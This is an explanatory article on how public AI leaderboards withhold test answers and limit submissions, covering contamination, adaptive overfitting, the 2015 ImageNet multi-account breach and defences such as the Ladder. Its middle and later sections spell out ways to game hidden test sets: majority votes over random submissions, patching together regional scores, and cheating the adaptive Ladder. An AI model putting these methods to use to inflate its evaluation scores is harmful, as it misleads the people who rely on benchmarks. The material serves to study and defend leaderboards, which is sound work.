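# Restricted test-set access on public AI leaderboards and its effect on which models are evaluated and reported

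## Why test answers are withheld and submissions limited

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with correct answers and a scoring rule, on which researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks the models by their scores. These rankings matter commercially. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that chief executives now recite benchmark scores to their shareholders. To keep the scores trustworthy, many organisers withhold the answers, limit how often anyone can obtain a score, and test only some models. These rules also determine which models appear in the table.

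### Data splits and leaderboards

Machine learning systems learn from examples, so a fair test needs examples that the system has not learned from. Researchers therefore fit a model to a training set, compare versions of it on a development set (also called a validation set), whose answers are public, and use a test set for the final measurement. Leaderboards rank models by their scores on the official test set.

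In *50 Years of Data Science*, Donoho describes competitors submitting their models to a referee, who scores them on data the competitors cannot see. A score that the organisers compute this way on the official test set is an official score, while one that the developer computes, usually on public questions, is self-reported.

Any score carries chance error, because the questions are only a sample of those the organisers might have asked. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly. A score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The model's long-run score on similar questions is then probably within about 2.5 points of 80%, so another model that scores 81% may be no better. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. *Don't Use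 the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) plots error ranges for language models on a tool-use test of only 20 questions, where a score of 80% has a standard error of about 9 points. The paper advises against using the usual textbook method to calculate such ranges when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

### Contamination and adaptive overfitting

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. No one could tell them apart from their marks alone. Much of this exposure is accidental. Language model developers collect training text from the web in bulk, and according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), that text can include a benchmark's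 own files as well as blog posts and worked solutions that discuss its questions. Some practitioners also add test items to training data on purpose to climb a leaderboard.

When test answers are public, models can learn to reproduce much of a benchmark. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four base models (models that have been through only the first, bulk stage of training) a few solved examples and one new question, then let them keep generating text past the answer. Some continued with other questions from the same test set, in order, with the correct answers. Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the output matched the whole question, any options and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base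 reproduced 9% and under 1%, respectively.

ERNIE had the highest average of the four models across 20 benchmarks, 85.2. When Qin and colleagues marked every leaked question wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four. This correction is harsh because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions unaided, so the result does not show that ERNIE is the weakest. But buyers would have had no good reason to trust its original first place.

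Adaptive overfitting can happen even if no test question ever leaves the organisers' computers. It occurs when developers use earlier scores on a test set to make gains on it that do not carry over to new questions. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains the mechanism through a machine learning competition. A team submits a model, learns its score on hidden data, and keeps its latest change if the score rises or tries something else if it falls. The model then depends on the hidden data, because each score gives the team a little information about them. If most of the changes do nothing for the model's real ability, some will still raise the score by luck and the team will keep those, so the leaderboard score will gradually rise while true performance stays the same. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, quotes a 1973 warning that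 this form of "training on the testing data" often goes unnoticed until new test samples arrive.

Selection bias is the inflation of a reported score that somebody chose because it was the highest of several, and it needs no feedback at all. Take 20 models that would each score 80% in the long run, and give each a different set of 1,000 questions. Chance spreads their scores, and the best of the 20 comes out, on average, at about 82.4%. A fresh test of that model would bring it back to about 80%. (If all 20 answer the same questions, luck affects them more evenly and the excess is smaller.)

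### Three separate restrictions

The terms "private benchmark" and "closed leaderboard" can refer to any of three rules, which people often treat as one. A benchmark may have one of these rules without the other two.

The most familiar restriction is to withhold the correct answers, and sometimes the questions as well. This guards against contamination, and it has to begin before release because web users soon copy a new benchmark into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that even benchmarks with controlled access can reach training data indirectly. Testing can also expose the questions, because organisers who test a company's model on the company's own servers must send it the questions. An unpublished test set shared with outside companies in this way is only semi-private.

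Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five kinds and argue that a private test set prevents only one, the appearance of test items in training data. A secret genomics test built from published case reports still favours a model that trained on those reports. A forecasting question doesn't work as a test if the outcome became known before training ended. New questions may follow an old template, and an AI agent with web access may find the answers during the test. These are sound objections to treating secrecy as a complete solution, but the kind of contamination it prevents is also the kind that caused the collapse in ERNIE's scores.

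Withholding test questions also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors, as *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) points out. Its example is GSM8K, whose questions are public, so other researchers were able to correct the errors in them. Two 2025-era models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B, made the same number of mistakes on the original version, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the cleaned one. Nobody outside the organising team could have discovered this difference if the questions had been secret.

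A submission limit caps how many times an entrant can have a model scored on the official test set in a given period. It is meant to reduce adaptive overfitting, since fewer scores give developers less information for tuning their models to the test. Withholding the answers is a weak defence on its own because developers can still learn about the test from their scores. A submission limit does not help if the answers are already in the training data.

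An admission rule is the set of criteria organisers use to decide which models they will test. Running a large model through a long test costs money and staff time, so an organiser with a small budget has to ration it. An admission rule guards against the two threats only indirectly, by reducing the number of scorings. A submission limit leaves the developer to decide which candidates to send, whereas an admission rule gives the organisers part of that decision. A candidate is any model or variant that could have gone forward for an official score, whether or not it did.

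### How the practice developed

The shared test with a neutral scorer took its modern form in speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, complained in a published letter that work on the subject was "an experience, not an experiment", and most American research on it stopped. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the speech researcher, recounts how his group at IBM answered the complaint from 1972 onwards by comparing algorithms on stable training and test sets with automatic scoring. Charles Wayne adopted the idea in 1986 for a speech programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and made rival research groups compete on the same material. Some said it felt like being back in kindergarten, but according to a recollection quoted in *Datasets*, researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.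 DARPA later extended the method to text retrieval and machine translation. In text retrieval, the TREC evaluations have used surprise topics and central judging, which Cruz and Aji count among the precedents for sealed tests of language models.

Large public contests followed. The Netflix Prize ran from 2006 to 2009 and drew 44,014 submissions. The company kept about three million film ratings secret, using half for a running leaderboard and half to pick the winner. Kaggle, a contest company founded in 2010, made that arrangement routine. Its contests show a public ranking throughout and use a separate test set only once, to decide the final order (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019). The yearly ImageNet contest in image recognition, held from 2010 to 2017, also limited submissions, though one entrant evaded the limit in 2015. All these contests relied on organisers knowing or controlling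 what a model had learned from. With language models they can do neither, as Hardt observes in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, because developers train the models on the web. Some organisers now publish one set of questions for developers to practise on and score models on a second, private set. Scale AI, a data company, ranks models on questions that it does not publish.

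### From twenty candidates to one published score

An imaginary company shows how these rules combine. It has built 20 candidate models that differ in their training data, training length and the instructions that accompany each question. It runs all 20 on a development set of 1,000 public questions, and they score between 74% and 84%. Outsiders will probably see one of these self-reported scores, or none. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers from four decades, lists as a recurring complaint that a bare score conceals the development budget, meaning how much trying it took to reach that score. A reader who knew that 84% was the best of 20 would discount it a little. Contamination may also have distorted the comparison, because public questions favour whichever candidate had the most of them in its training data.

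The leaderboard allows each entrant three official scorings, so the company submits its top three candidates, which scored 84%, 83.5% and 83%. The other seventeen get no official score and drop out of public view. The fourth-placed candidate scored 82.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so that candidate could easily be the best of the twenty, but no one will find out without an official score.

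The next step is admission. Suppose the organisers accept only models that the public can use, so they turn down the third candidate, an internal version that the company has no plans to sell. A typical leaderboard does not list refused models, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether a refused model ever existed.

The organisers run the remaining two candidates in their own harness, the software that presents questions to a model and manages its memory, tools and answers. They score 80% and 81.2%, both lower than on the development set. Part of the drop is due to selection bias, since the company chose these candidates for their high development scores, which reflected luck as well as quality. The rest might come from contamination of the public questions, harder official questions or the change of harness. Comparing development and official scores for all 20 candidates would help to separate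 these causes, but 18 have no official score.

Finally, the company decides which scores to publish. Some leaderboards let entrants see a score before choosing whether to make it public, so the company will publish the 81.2% and withhold the 80%. Choosing the higher of two official scores reintroduces a small selection bias. If both had disappointed, the company could have published neither and announced the 84% from the development set. Cruz and Aji are right that closed tests leave this incentive in place, since a company can still try many versions in private and disclose only the flattering result. Academic publishing also filters results. *Datasets* describes a publication bias that leads researchers to report a model only if it clearly improves on earlier ones, and suggests this as one possible reason why reusing the same test sets has done less damage than textbooks warned.

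The leaderboard now lists only one of the 20 candidates. The withdrawn candidate scored lower than the listed model, and the unsent ones were probably weaker on average, but the refused one may have been better. Outsiders see none of this, although the reasons for the 19 absences matter to anyone comparing models. Judging a restriction requires knowing both how much error it keeps out of the official scores and how much it hides about the models that have no official score.

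## What leaderboard rules say and how they have been evaded

The imaginary company could send three candidates for official scoring, while real organisers have set limits from one to 999. Their rules cover who may enter, what entrants must send and how often, and what they get back. The feedback matters as much as the limit, because an entrant who receives one overall score learns far less about the hidden answers than one who receives a separate score for each part of the test.

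### Four ways to run an official test

The cheapest arrangement is to publish the test questions and keep only the answers secret. Entrants run their models on their own computers and upload the predictions, which the organisers' server scores. The ImageNet contest worked this way. Under its 2015 rules, the organisers held 150,000 hand-labelled photographs that were not in the training data. They released 50,000 with labels for development and 100,000 without labels for the test. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, work the same way. But entrants can label the test questions by hand or ask a stronger model to answer them, and organisers cannot tell from the predictions alone.

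Other organisers withhold the questions too, and ask for the model instead of its answers. Entrants to SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia passages, send Stanford a working model, and the organisers run it on questions that no entrant has seen. Stanford NLP Group's *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* points out that having the code also lets the organisers run old entries on new questions later, to narrow the error range or to see whether the models still do well.

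Chakravarti, Castelli and colleagues (2019), in *The TechQA Dataset*, describe a stricter version that IBM built for technical support questions. Entrants package their system as a Docker image, a file containing a program and everything it needs to run. IBM then runs it on 490 secret questions with no network connection, so the system can't look up answers or copy the questions out. However, the questions came from IBM's public forums, where anyone could read the accepted answers. IBM asked entrants not to use those sites, but it had to trust them to comply, because cutting the network during the test couldn't prevent a model from training on the forums beforehand.

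Handing over a model is also impractical for companies that sell access to large models but keep the models secret. The organisers instead send the questions to the company's servers and score the answers, so the test set is only semi-private. The developer may submit nothing and depend on the organisers to choose its model. ARC Prize, for example, publishes criteria for the models it will test. Private scoring before release can also give developers feedback, as happened on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

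The last arrangement uses a hidden set once, at the end. OpenKBP, a 2020 contest in planning radiation treatment, let each team enter one model and kept the scores secret from everyone, even the team itself, until the contest closed. A team could upload more than once, but only its last upload counted. When siriwillems (2020) asked about this in the forum thread *Evaluation Test Set*, another entrant worried that a formatting mistake would go unnoticed. The organisers promised to contact any team whose file was invalid. They would not publish scores early, because teams could learn something about the test set even from a competitor's score and might start to use it as a development set.

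Few organisers go that far. The organisers of a 2021 contest on decoding brain signals wrote in CodaLab's *NeurIPS 2021 BEETL Competition* forum that a single attempt would be the ideal test, but they allowed one a day with visible scores. They did not want to give people who had worked for over two months only a final result. They also feared that delays on CodaLab, the website that hosted the contest, would push last-minute entries past the deadline.

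Many contests, including Kaggle's, compromise by using a public portion of the test set for the running ranking and a private portion for the final order. On Kaggle, competitors normally nominate a few final submissions before they see any private scores. In one contest on DrivenData, another competition site, the organisers automatically counted each entrant's best private score. In the DrivenData thread *Will there be a hidden private test set or the final ranking*, an entrant objected that submitting more would then raise the chance of winning, and the organisers replied that they allowed only three submissions a day. The objection is still a good one, because someone could retrain the same model from 90 different random starting points, submit all 90 versions in a month, and be ranked on the luckiest. This introduces selection bias into the private scores, which were supposed to be free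 of it.

Some organisers also hide the size of the test set. In *Test set size and final submission selection*, Adilours asked how many medical exams a DrivenData test contained, to judge which differences on the public ranking were more than noise. The organisers declined to give the number or the split. Without the number, neither entrants nor readers of the leaderboard can calculate a standard error.

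### How the limits compare

Submission limits differ in their reasons and in their effect on which candidates get a score. The German university TU Darmstadt (2018) let users of DND, its benchmark for removing noise from photographs, submit as often as they liked until the end of June 2018. It then limited them to five submissions a month to stop people tuning on the test set. TUM's *Register* page for ScanNet, a three-dimensional vision benchmark, is stricter, requiring entrants to use the test data only once, for their final system, and to do all their tuning on the training data. But the server only blocks updates to a method's results for two weeks after each submission, so a team that ignored the rule could score one method about 26 times a year.

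Google's rules for two question-answering tests separate practice runs from official submissions. Entrants to EfficientQA may make one official submission every three days, according to Google's *Submit to the EfficientQA leaderboard*. They may also run unlimited trials on 100 development questions, so they can catch packaging errors without using up an official submission. For the related Natural Questions test, Google's *User FAQ* says official attempts are limited to prevent a "Hill Climb", that is, adaptive overfitting.

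The ALTA 2024 shared task, a contest to find the machine-written sentences in news articles, set a different submission limit in each of three phases. According to *Overview of the 2024 ALTA Shared Task* (Mollá, Xu and colleagues, 2024), participants could first make up to 100 submissions on a test set of 500 articles with public labels. Each team then had three submissions on 1,000 new articles with withheld labels, and these decided the ranking. Since the contest ended, anyone has been able to submit up to 999 times on the same 1,000 articles, and Mollá and colleagues encourage new teams to compare their systems with the published results. The comparison is uneven because a newcomer can report the best of several hundred tries, while the original teams had three. A paper that cites an ALTA score needs to give the phase and the number of attempts.

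The UNICORN challenge, which tests large medical AI models, limited submissions during the development stage. cdancette (2025), in *Validation*, complained that two submissions for the whole validation phase were very few. The team had several versions of its model and could not tell which one to enter. The organisers answered that running such models is expensive, especially on images, and that they had to divide their computing budget fairly. For image tasks, the limit covered only the encoder, the large component that turns a picture into numbers, so teams could attach different small components to the same encoder without using up a submission. The organisers also mentioned a limit of five algorithms per task, said they might allow more submissions later, and advised teams to do most of their testing locally.

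This limit was set more because of cost than to prevent overfitting, but it also affects which models are listed. A team with two submissions and six versions has to drop four based on its own tests. Teams with plenty of their own data and computing power will probably choose well, while smaller teams will have to guess more.

Entrants can also get a submission limit raised by asking. In a 2020 contest on estimating the quality of machine translations, bicici had used all 30 submissions allowed on some tasks and asked for more in *Increasing the max submissions total* (2020). An organiser raised the total to 999, with a limit of five a day.

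| Leaderboard | Kept from entrants | Official scorings allowed | Who may enter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet test server, 2015 | Answers | 2 a week | Holders of an ImageNet account | ImageNet |
| ScanNet | Answers | Once, for the final system; two-week block after each submission | Registered users | TUM |
| DND | Answers | 5 a month from July 2018; no limit before | Users of the dataset | TU Darmstadt |
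| ALTA 2024 | Answers, after the first phase | 100 in development, 3 for the ranking, 999 afterwards | Student teams and, in a separate category, everyone else | Mollá and colleagues |
| Translation quality task, 2020 | Answers | 5 a day; total raised from 30 to 999 | Contest entrants | bicici |
| SQuAD | Questions and answers | No number on the leaderboard page | Anyone who supplies a working model | Stanford |
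| EfficientQA | Questions and answers | 1 every three days; unlimited trials on 100 development questions | Holders of a Google account | Google |
| UNICORN, validation phase | Questions and answers | 2, with exceptions for image tasks | Teams that supply a packaged model | cdancette |
| OpenKBP 2020 | Answers, and all scores until the close | 1 counts, the last | Teams, with one model each | siriwillems |
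| DrivenData contest | Scores on the private portion until the close | 3 a day; the best counts | Contest entrants | DrivenData |
| Intelligence Index v5 | Questions or answers in five of nine tests | None; the organisers run the tests | Models that the organisers choose to run | Artificial Analysis |

The number of scorings in the table is only a rough guide to how much an entrant can learn. A ScanNet team that follows the written rules gets one score, as does a team in OpenKBP. A team on the ImageNet server could get about 100 scores in a year without breaking any rule, and a team in the translation contest could get five in a day.

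### Private tests in the Artificial Analysis index

The final row of the table covers a different kind of leaderboard, the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks and is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In version 5, released on 27 October 2026, tests with private questions or withheld answers carry 60% of the weight (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 4 September 2026, the company had given the share as 40%, double that of version 4.1, and said it aimed to make the tests harder for AI developers to game.

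Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the five tests that make up the 60%. Three private tests, AA-Briefcase (91 office tasks across four scenarios), FrontierCode 2.0 (132 programming tasks) and AA-Omniscience (3,000 knowledge questions), carry 15% each. CritPt v2 (40 physics problems) carries 10%, and AutomationBench-AA (657 tasks in office software) carries 5%. Four tests that are not private carry the other 40%.

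"Private" test sets differ in how much is secret. In the September version, Artificial Analysis counted CritPt as held out because its solutions were secret; the October version uses a private subset of the questions. FrontierCode belongs to Cognition, which makes a coding agent. The benchmark's tasks are secret, but they come from open-source projects whose code is public. Artificial Analysis also publishes a sample of the AA-Omniscience questions, adjusted so that models score about the same on it as on the private set. Developers can practise on the sample, and a large gap between a model's two scores would suggest contamination.

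In the first results for version 5, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, or soon will be able to) grew from 3 points to 12. This is weak evidence that open-weight models had been doing well only on leaked questions, because the widest gaps were on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, and neither test is private. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 37%. Version 5 also added new tests and dropped old ones, so the gap may have grown simply because the tasks are harder.

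Secrecy also does not reduce chance error. On FrontierCode, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%, ahead of three models on 42%. With 132 tasks, the standard error at that level is as much as 4.3 points, so the order of those four could easily change on a different set of tasks. Artificial Analysis runs every task three times, which evens out variation between a model's runs but does not add new tasks.

### When the written limit is not the real one

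Written limits are sometimes wrong. In *Amount of submissions per day*, cadurosar (2020) asked how often entrants could submit to a contest on predicting how well neural networks perform on new data. Two documents gave the limit as five a day and a third gave it as three. The organisers settled on three. In DrivenData's *Number of submissions*, an entrant had read that the limit was one a day but found that the site accepted only one every three days. The organisers replied that the software setting was authoritative and that they would correct the text.

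A contest site can also accept more submissions than its rules allow. leogautheron (2018), in *Maximum number of submissions not enforced?*, reported making three submissions in one day to a machine learning contest with a limit of two, and asked whether to keep to the limit voluntarily. Two of the three had failed to run, so the extra submission mattered little. The organisers guessed that someone had been repairing the website at the time. All three problems came to light because an honest entrant asked about them, which someone who wanted extra scores would have had no reason to do.

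### The ImageNet breach of 2015

The best-documented evasion involved the Chinese technology company Baidu. On 19 May 2015, ImageNet's organisers announced that one group had got round the limit of two test submissions a week by opening several accounts. On 2 June they named Baidu and reported that its team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit allowed about 48 over that period. The team made more than 40 submissions over five days in March.

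The notice described two gains from the extra scores, which amount to selection bias (a "small but potentially significant advantage") and adaptive overfitting. The selection bias was small. The test had 100,000 images, so the score of a model with 95% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. The best of 200 equally good versions would score on average at most about 0.2 points above their true accuracy, and less if the versions made many of the same mistakes. This advantage matters only if rivals are within a few tenths of a point of each other. Estimating the adaptive overfitting would require knowing how the team used its scores.

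The ImageNet organisers told Baidu that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' results, and asked it not to submit to the server or the contest for 12 months. In a message that the organisers published with the notice, signed by Ren Wu, who led the work, the team apologised for "this mistake" and said it had made about 200 submissions. Baidu then held an inquiry, which found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules in image recognition*. The company dismissed Wu.

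Wu soon changed his position, telling AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless. dswalter's *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* quotes his argument, which relied on the wording of the server page: "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week". If "you" meant each person, a paper with five authors could make about 260 submissions over the life of the project, well above the team's 200. As dswalter replies, such a rule would reward large teams for adding names, and no other team seems to have read it that way.

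Even under Wu's reading, five people could have made only ten submissions a week, or twenty if the five days in March fell across two weeks. The team made more than 40. Five people also would not have needed 30 accounts. Still, the rule was loosely worded, and later organisers have often avoided the problem by setting limits for each team and forbidding multiple accounts.

### Suspected accounts and a trick within the rules

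ImageNet could act because it had linked the accounts to one company, but the organisers of the VIPriors contests could not prove their suspicions. These contests ran from 2020 to 2023 and asked entrants to train image and video models on very little data. The organisers withheld the test labels and limited how often entrants could have their work scored. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues, 2025) reports that they saw some evidence of competitors registering several accounts to get round the limit, but took no action.

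The VIPriors organizers also required a technical report on a team's method before its entry could appear in the final ranking. A report can reveal that a model was trained on forbidden data, but it is much less likely to reveal that a team made 60 submissions from three accounts, because the finished model looks the same either way. The rankings may therefore contain some selection bias, but nobody knows which entries it affects.

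Teams in the 2023 Algonauts contest had to predict the activity in people's brains as they looked at photographs. The website gave an overall score and let entrants download 495 separate scores for different brain regions. In *Issue*, the entrant huze (2023) explained on the contest forum how to use these regional scores to raise the overall score without extra accounts. An entrant submits several different models and downloads the regional scores for each. For every small patch of the brain, a script copies the prediction from the submission that did best in the surrounding region. The entrant then submits the combined predictions as a new model.

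Huze's first four submissions scored between 54.7 and 56.1, and the patchwork made from them scored higher, at 57.2. A second patchwork, made from all eight submissions up to then, scored 58.3, while the best of the eight scored 57.5. Huze's script had predicted about 60 for the second patchwork, so the gain was smaller than the regional scores had indicated.

Some of that gain may have been real. The four original models differed considerably, and if one predicted a certain region better, a combined model should use it there. Entrants could make the same choice honestly with development data. The contest did not score the combined model on fresh data, so no one can say how much of the 1.1 points from the first attempt would have carried over. The episode does show that a limit on submissions offers little protection if every submission returns hundreds of numbers, since four submissions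 were enough here.

The organisers had known about the risk and accepted it because they thought the regional scores were useful to participants. They pointed out that they limited daily and total submissions, banned multiple accounts and required winners to share their code. Anyone who won by overfitting would also have to defend the method in a written report and at a conference. Huze had suggested a cleaner solution, a second test set scored only once, but the organisers decided not to change the contest while it was running. Their safeguards would probably have caught a patchwork in first place, since the winner's code would reveal it, but an entrant in tenth place did not have to share any code.

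### From permission to conduct

Rule pages are good evidence of who may enter, how many scores they may collect and how much information each score gives them, but poor evidence of what entrants did. For instance, Mollá and colleagues give the ALTA limit of 100 development submissions but not how many each team used. Finding that out requires the server's records. ImageNet is unusual in having published some, with graphs that compare the Baidu accounts' activity with everyone else's. Even complete server records would omit the candidates that a team tested privately and never submitted.

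## Mathematical results on repeated submissions

Leaderboard rules limit how many scores an entrant can collect, and researchers have worked out how far a given number of scores can mislead. Their results bound the gap between the scores of k models on one hidden test set of n questions and the models' true accuracy, meaning the share of an endless supply of similar questions that each model would get right. The bound depends heavily on whether entrants choose their models before or after they see any scores.

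### Models fixed in advance

Suppose an entrant finishes all k models before seeing any score. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far an average of n independent results can fall from its long-run value. For a single model, the chance that its score misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so for k models the figure is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take this as their starting point:

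P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·e^(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin that covers all k models at once with 95% confidence:

ε = √( ln(2k/0.05) / 2n )

On a test of 10,000 questions, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.1 for 200 models and 3.0 for a million. It grows with the square root of (log k)/n, where k is the number of models and n the number of questions, so extra models widen it only slightly. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard method can beat this rate in general.

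### When scores guide the next model

The formula assumes that the models are fixed in advance, so it fails once adaptive overfitting is possible. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), summarising earlier work in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, note that the worst-case error then grows with the square root of k/n. On the same test set, the worst-case error would be a thousand times as large after a million submissions as after one.

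An entrant with no knowledge of the subject can use repeated submissions to score above chance on a test of 10,000 yes/no questions. The entrant submits 200 sets of random answers, each of which gets about half the questions right, give or take half a percentage point. The entrant keeps each set that scores above 50% and reverses every answer in each set that scores below, which turns 49.6%, for example, into 50.4%. The 200 sets now score slightly above chance, at 50.4% on average. The entrant then takes a majority vote of the sets on every question, tossing a coin for ties, and submits the result.

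Each set's advantage is tiny, but the vote combines 200 of them. On a typical question about 100.8 of the 200 votes are correct, with a usual spread of about 7 either way, so the majority is right about 54.5% of the time. In general the vote gains (1/π)·√(k/n), which is 4.5 points here and more than twice the margin for 200 models fixed in advance. The entrant still has no skill, and the same procedure would score 50% on new questions. (Submitting the luckiest of the 200 random sets, with no vote, would gain only about 1.4 points.)

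In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) proves that the gain grows with √(k/n) and gives a short program for the vote. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) tried the vote on 1,000 simulated test questions and raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, close to what the formula predicts. The vote combines random answers, but honest teams do something similar when they combine the models that scored best on the leaderboard. The patchwork of brain-activity predictions in the Algonauts contest used the same idea more efficiently.

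### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard that withstands this kind of attack without limiting submissions. Their method, the Ladder, gives an entrant a new score only after a clear improvement. The organisers first fix a step size, say 1 point. For each submission they then:

1. compute the model's score on the hidden test set;
2. compare it with the entrant's best published score;
3. publish the new score, rounded to the nearest step, if it is higher by more than one step;
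4. otherwise publish the old best score again.

Suppose the entrant's published best score is 80%. Models that score 60% and 80.4% both leave it at 80%, so the entrant cannot tell them apart. A model that scores 81.3% raises it to 81%, and a later model must score above 82% to raise it again.

Voting works poorly against the Ladder because random answer sets soon stop beating the best previous score, so the entrant learns nothing about most of them. Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a test with 12,000 hidden labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. The error grew quickly with the number of submissions under ordinary scoring, but stayed within the range expected from chance alone under the Ladder.

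The proof counts the possible histories of the published score. If every update raises the score by at least η, there can be only about 1/η updates, so everything the entrant learns fits into a short list of when the score changed and to what. Each possible list leads to one particular next model, which limits the number of models that could ever arise, and the fixed-model formula applies to all of them together. Reducing η makes the published score less coarse but allows more histories. With the best choice of η, the published score stays within an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true accuracy of the entrant's best model so far.

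The error bound grows slowly with the number of submissions, which appears only inside the logarithm, but the cube root means it also shrinks slowly as questions are added. Zheng calculates that a leaderboard accurate to 1 point would need about a million questions. This leaves out logarithmic factors, which raise the figure to roughly 12 million when an entrant makes 200 submissions. For 200 submissions on 10,000 questions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees an error of at most about 15 points, far more than the vote gains on an unprotected leaderboard. The guarantee is more useful when there are very many submissions, since a million submissions raise the limit only to about 19 points, whereas a million random sets of answers would reveal almost every answer on an ordinary leaderboard. These are worst-case figures, and Zheng notes that the Ladder may do better in practice, since he knew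 of no attack that reaches the limit.

Choosing the step is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets its own step. It publishes a new score if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference between the two models. When they reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality with it, using 1,785 real submissions, the top ten barely changed. But Zheng found a way to cheat this version. The entrant starts with half yes and half no answers, then changes one yes to no and one no to yes in each new submission. If both changes are correct, the score rises by two questions. The standard error is only about 1.4 questions because the two sets of answers differ on so few, so the rule publishes the new score. A fixed step of 1 point would have hidden the gain.

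The Ladder also relies on each entrant having only one account. In Zheng's version of the bound, the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission gets a score every time, as on an ordinary leaderboard. A team with 30 accounts, like Baidu's in 2015, would have weakened the bound considerably. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter variant that keeps one Ladder for each rank and ignores who is submitting.

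Hardt's 2017 paper improves the error to order n^(−0.4) by adding random noise to the comparisons and to the published scores. It also proves that any rule that publishes scores close to the exact test result, including the original Ladder, has a worst-case error of at least order n^(−1/3). The proof uses an entrant who already knows some answers for certain. By getting these wrong at first and correcting a few at a time, the entrant can make each new random set look like an improvement and so keep getting feedback. In Hardt's simulations, noise about three times the standard error of a score removed most of the majority vote's gain. In the example above, it would cut the gain from 4.5 points to about 1.4.

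### Small test sets and the bootstrap

Medical contests often have only a few hundred patients. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, showed that on tests this small the Ladder reveals too much information each time it publishes a score. Their simulated contest had 120 patients, about 40 of them on the public leaderboard, and 1,000 measurements per patient. They shuffled the outcomes so that no measurement could predict them.

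The attacker builds 1,000 models, each using one measurement, and submits them in turn. The last one to change the published score must fit the leaderboard patients well by luck. The attacker keeps that measurement, pairs it with each of the other 999, submits all of those, and repeats. After ten rounds and nearly 10,000 submissions, the model's error on the public leaderboard was about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means no better than predicting the average. Its expected error on new patients was still about 1. The attack also overfitted real brain-scan data from 628 people in an Alzheimer's study, and the overfitting grew with each round. A stricter test for improvement reduced the overfitting but did not eliminate it.

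Their remedy, LadderBoot, publishes an approximate score. The organisers draw patients at random from the leaderboard set, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a sample of the original size (a bootstrap sample). Some patients appear more than once and others not at all, so the score on this sample differs a little from the real one. The organisers average the scores of several such samples and publish the average. With 10 samples, the average was imprecise enough that it was hard to see which model had moved the score. With 100 or 1,000, it was so close to the real score that the attacker could still tell.

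An attacker can average out the noise by submitting the same model many times. Chaibub Neto and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting repeat submissions and still limiting the number of submissions, though perhaps to 30 or 300 instead of 3. They could not prove a safe number for this kind of contest, and suggest organisers estimate one in trial runs. Hardt points out that bootstrap variants have no better theoretical guarantee than the Ladder, so the evidence in their favour comes from simulations.

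### The reusable holdout

The Ladder tracks only an entrant's best model, while a second approach aims to score every model accurately. This approach grew out of *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), and *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applied it to repeated use of one hidden dataset, or holdout. The 2015 paper's algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's scores on the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics that barely change if any one record changes.

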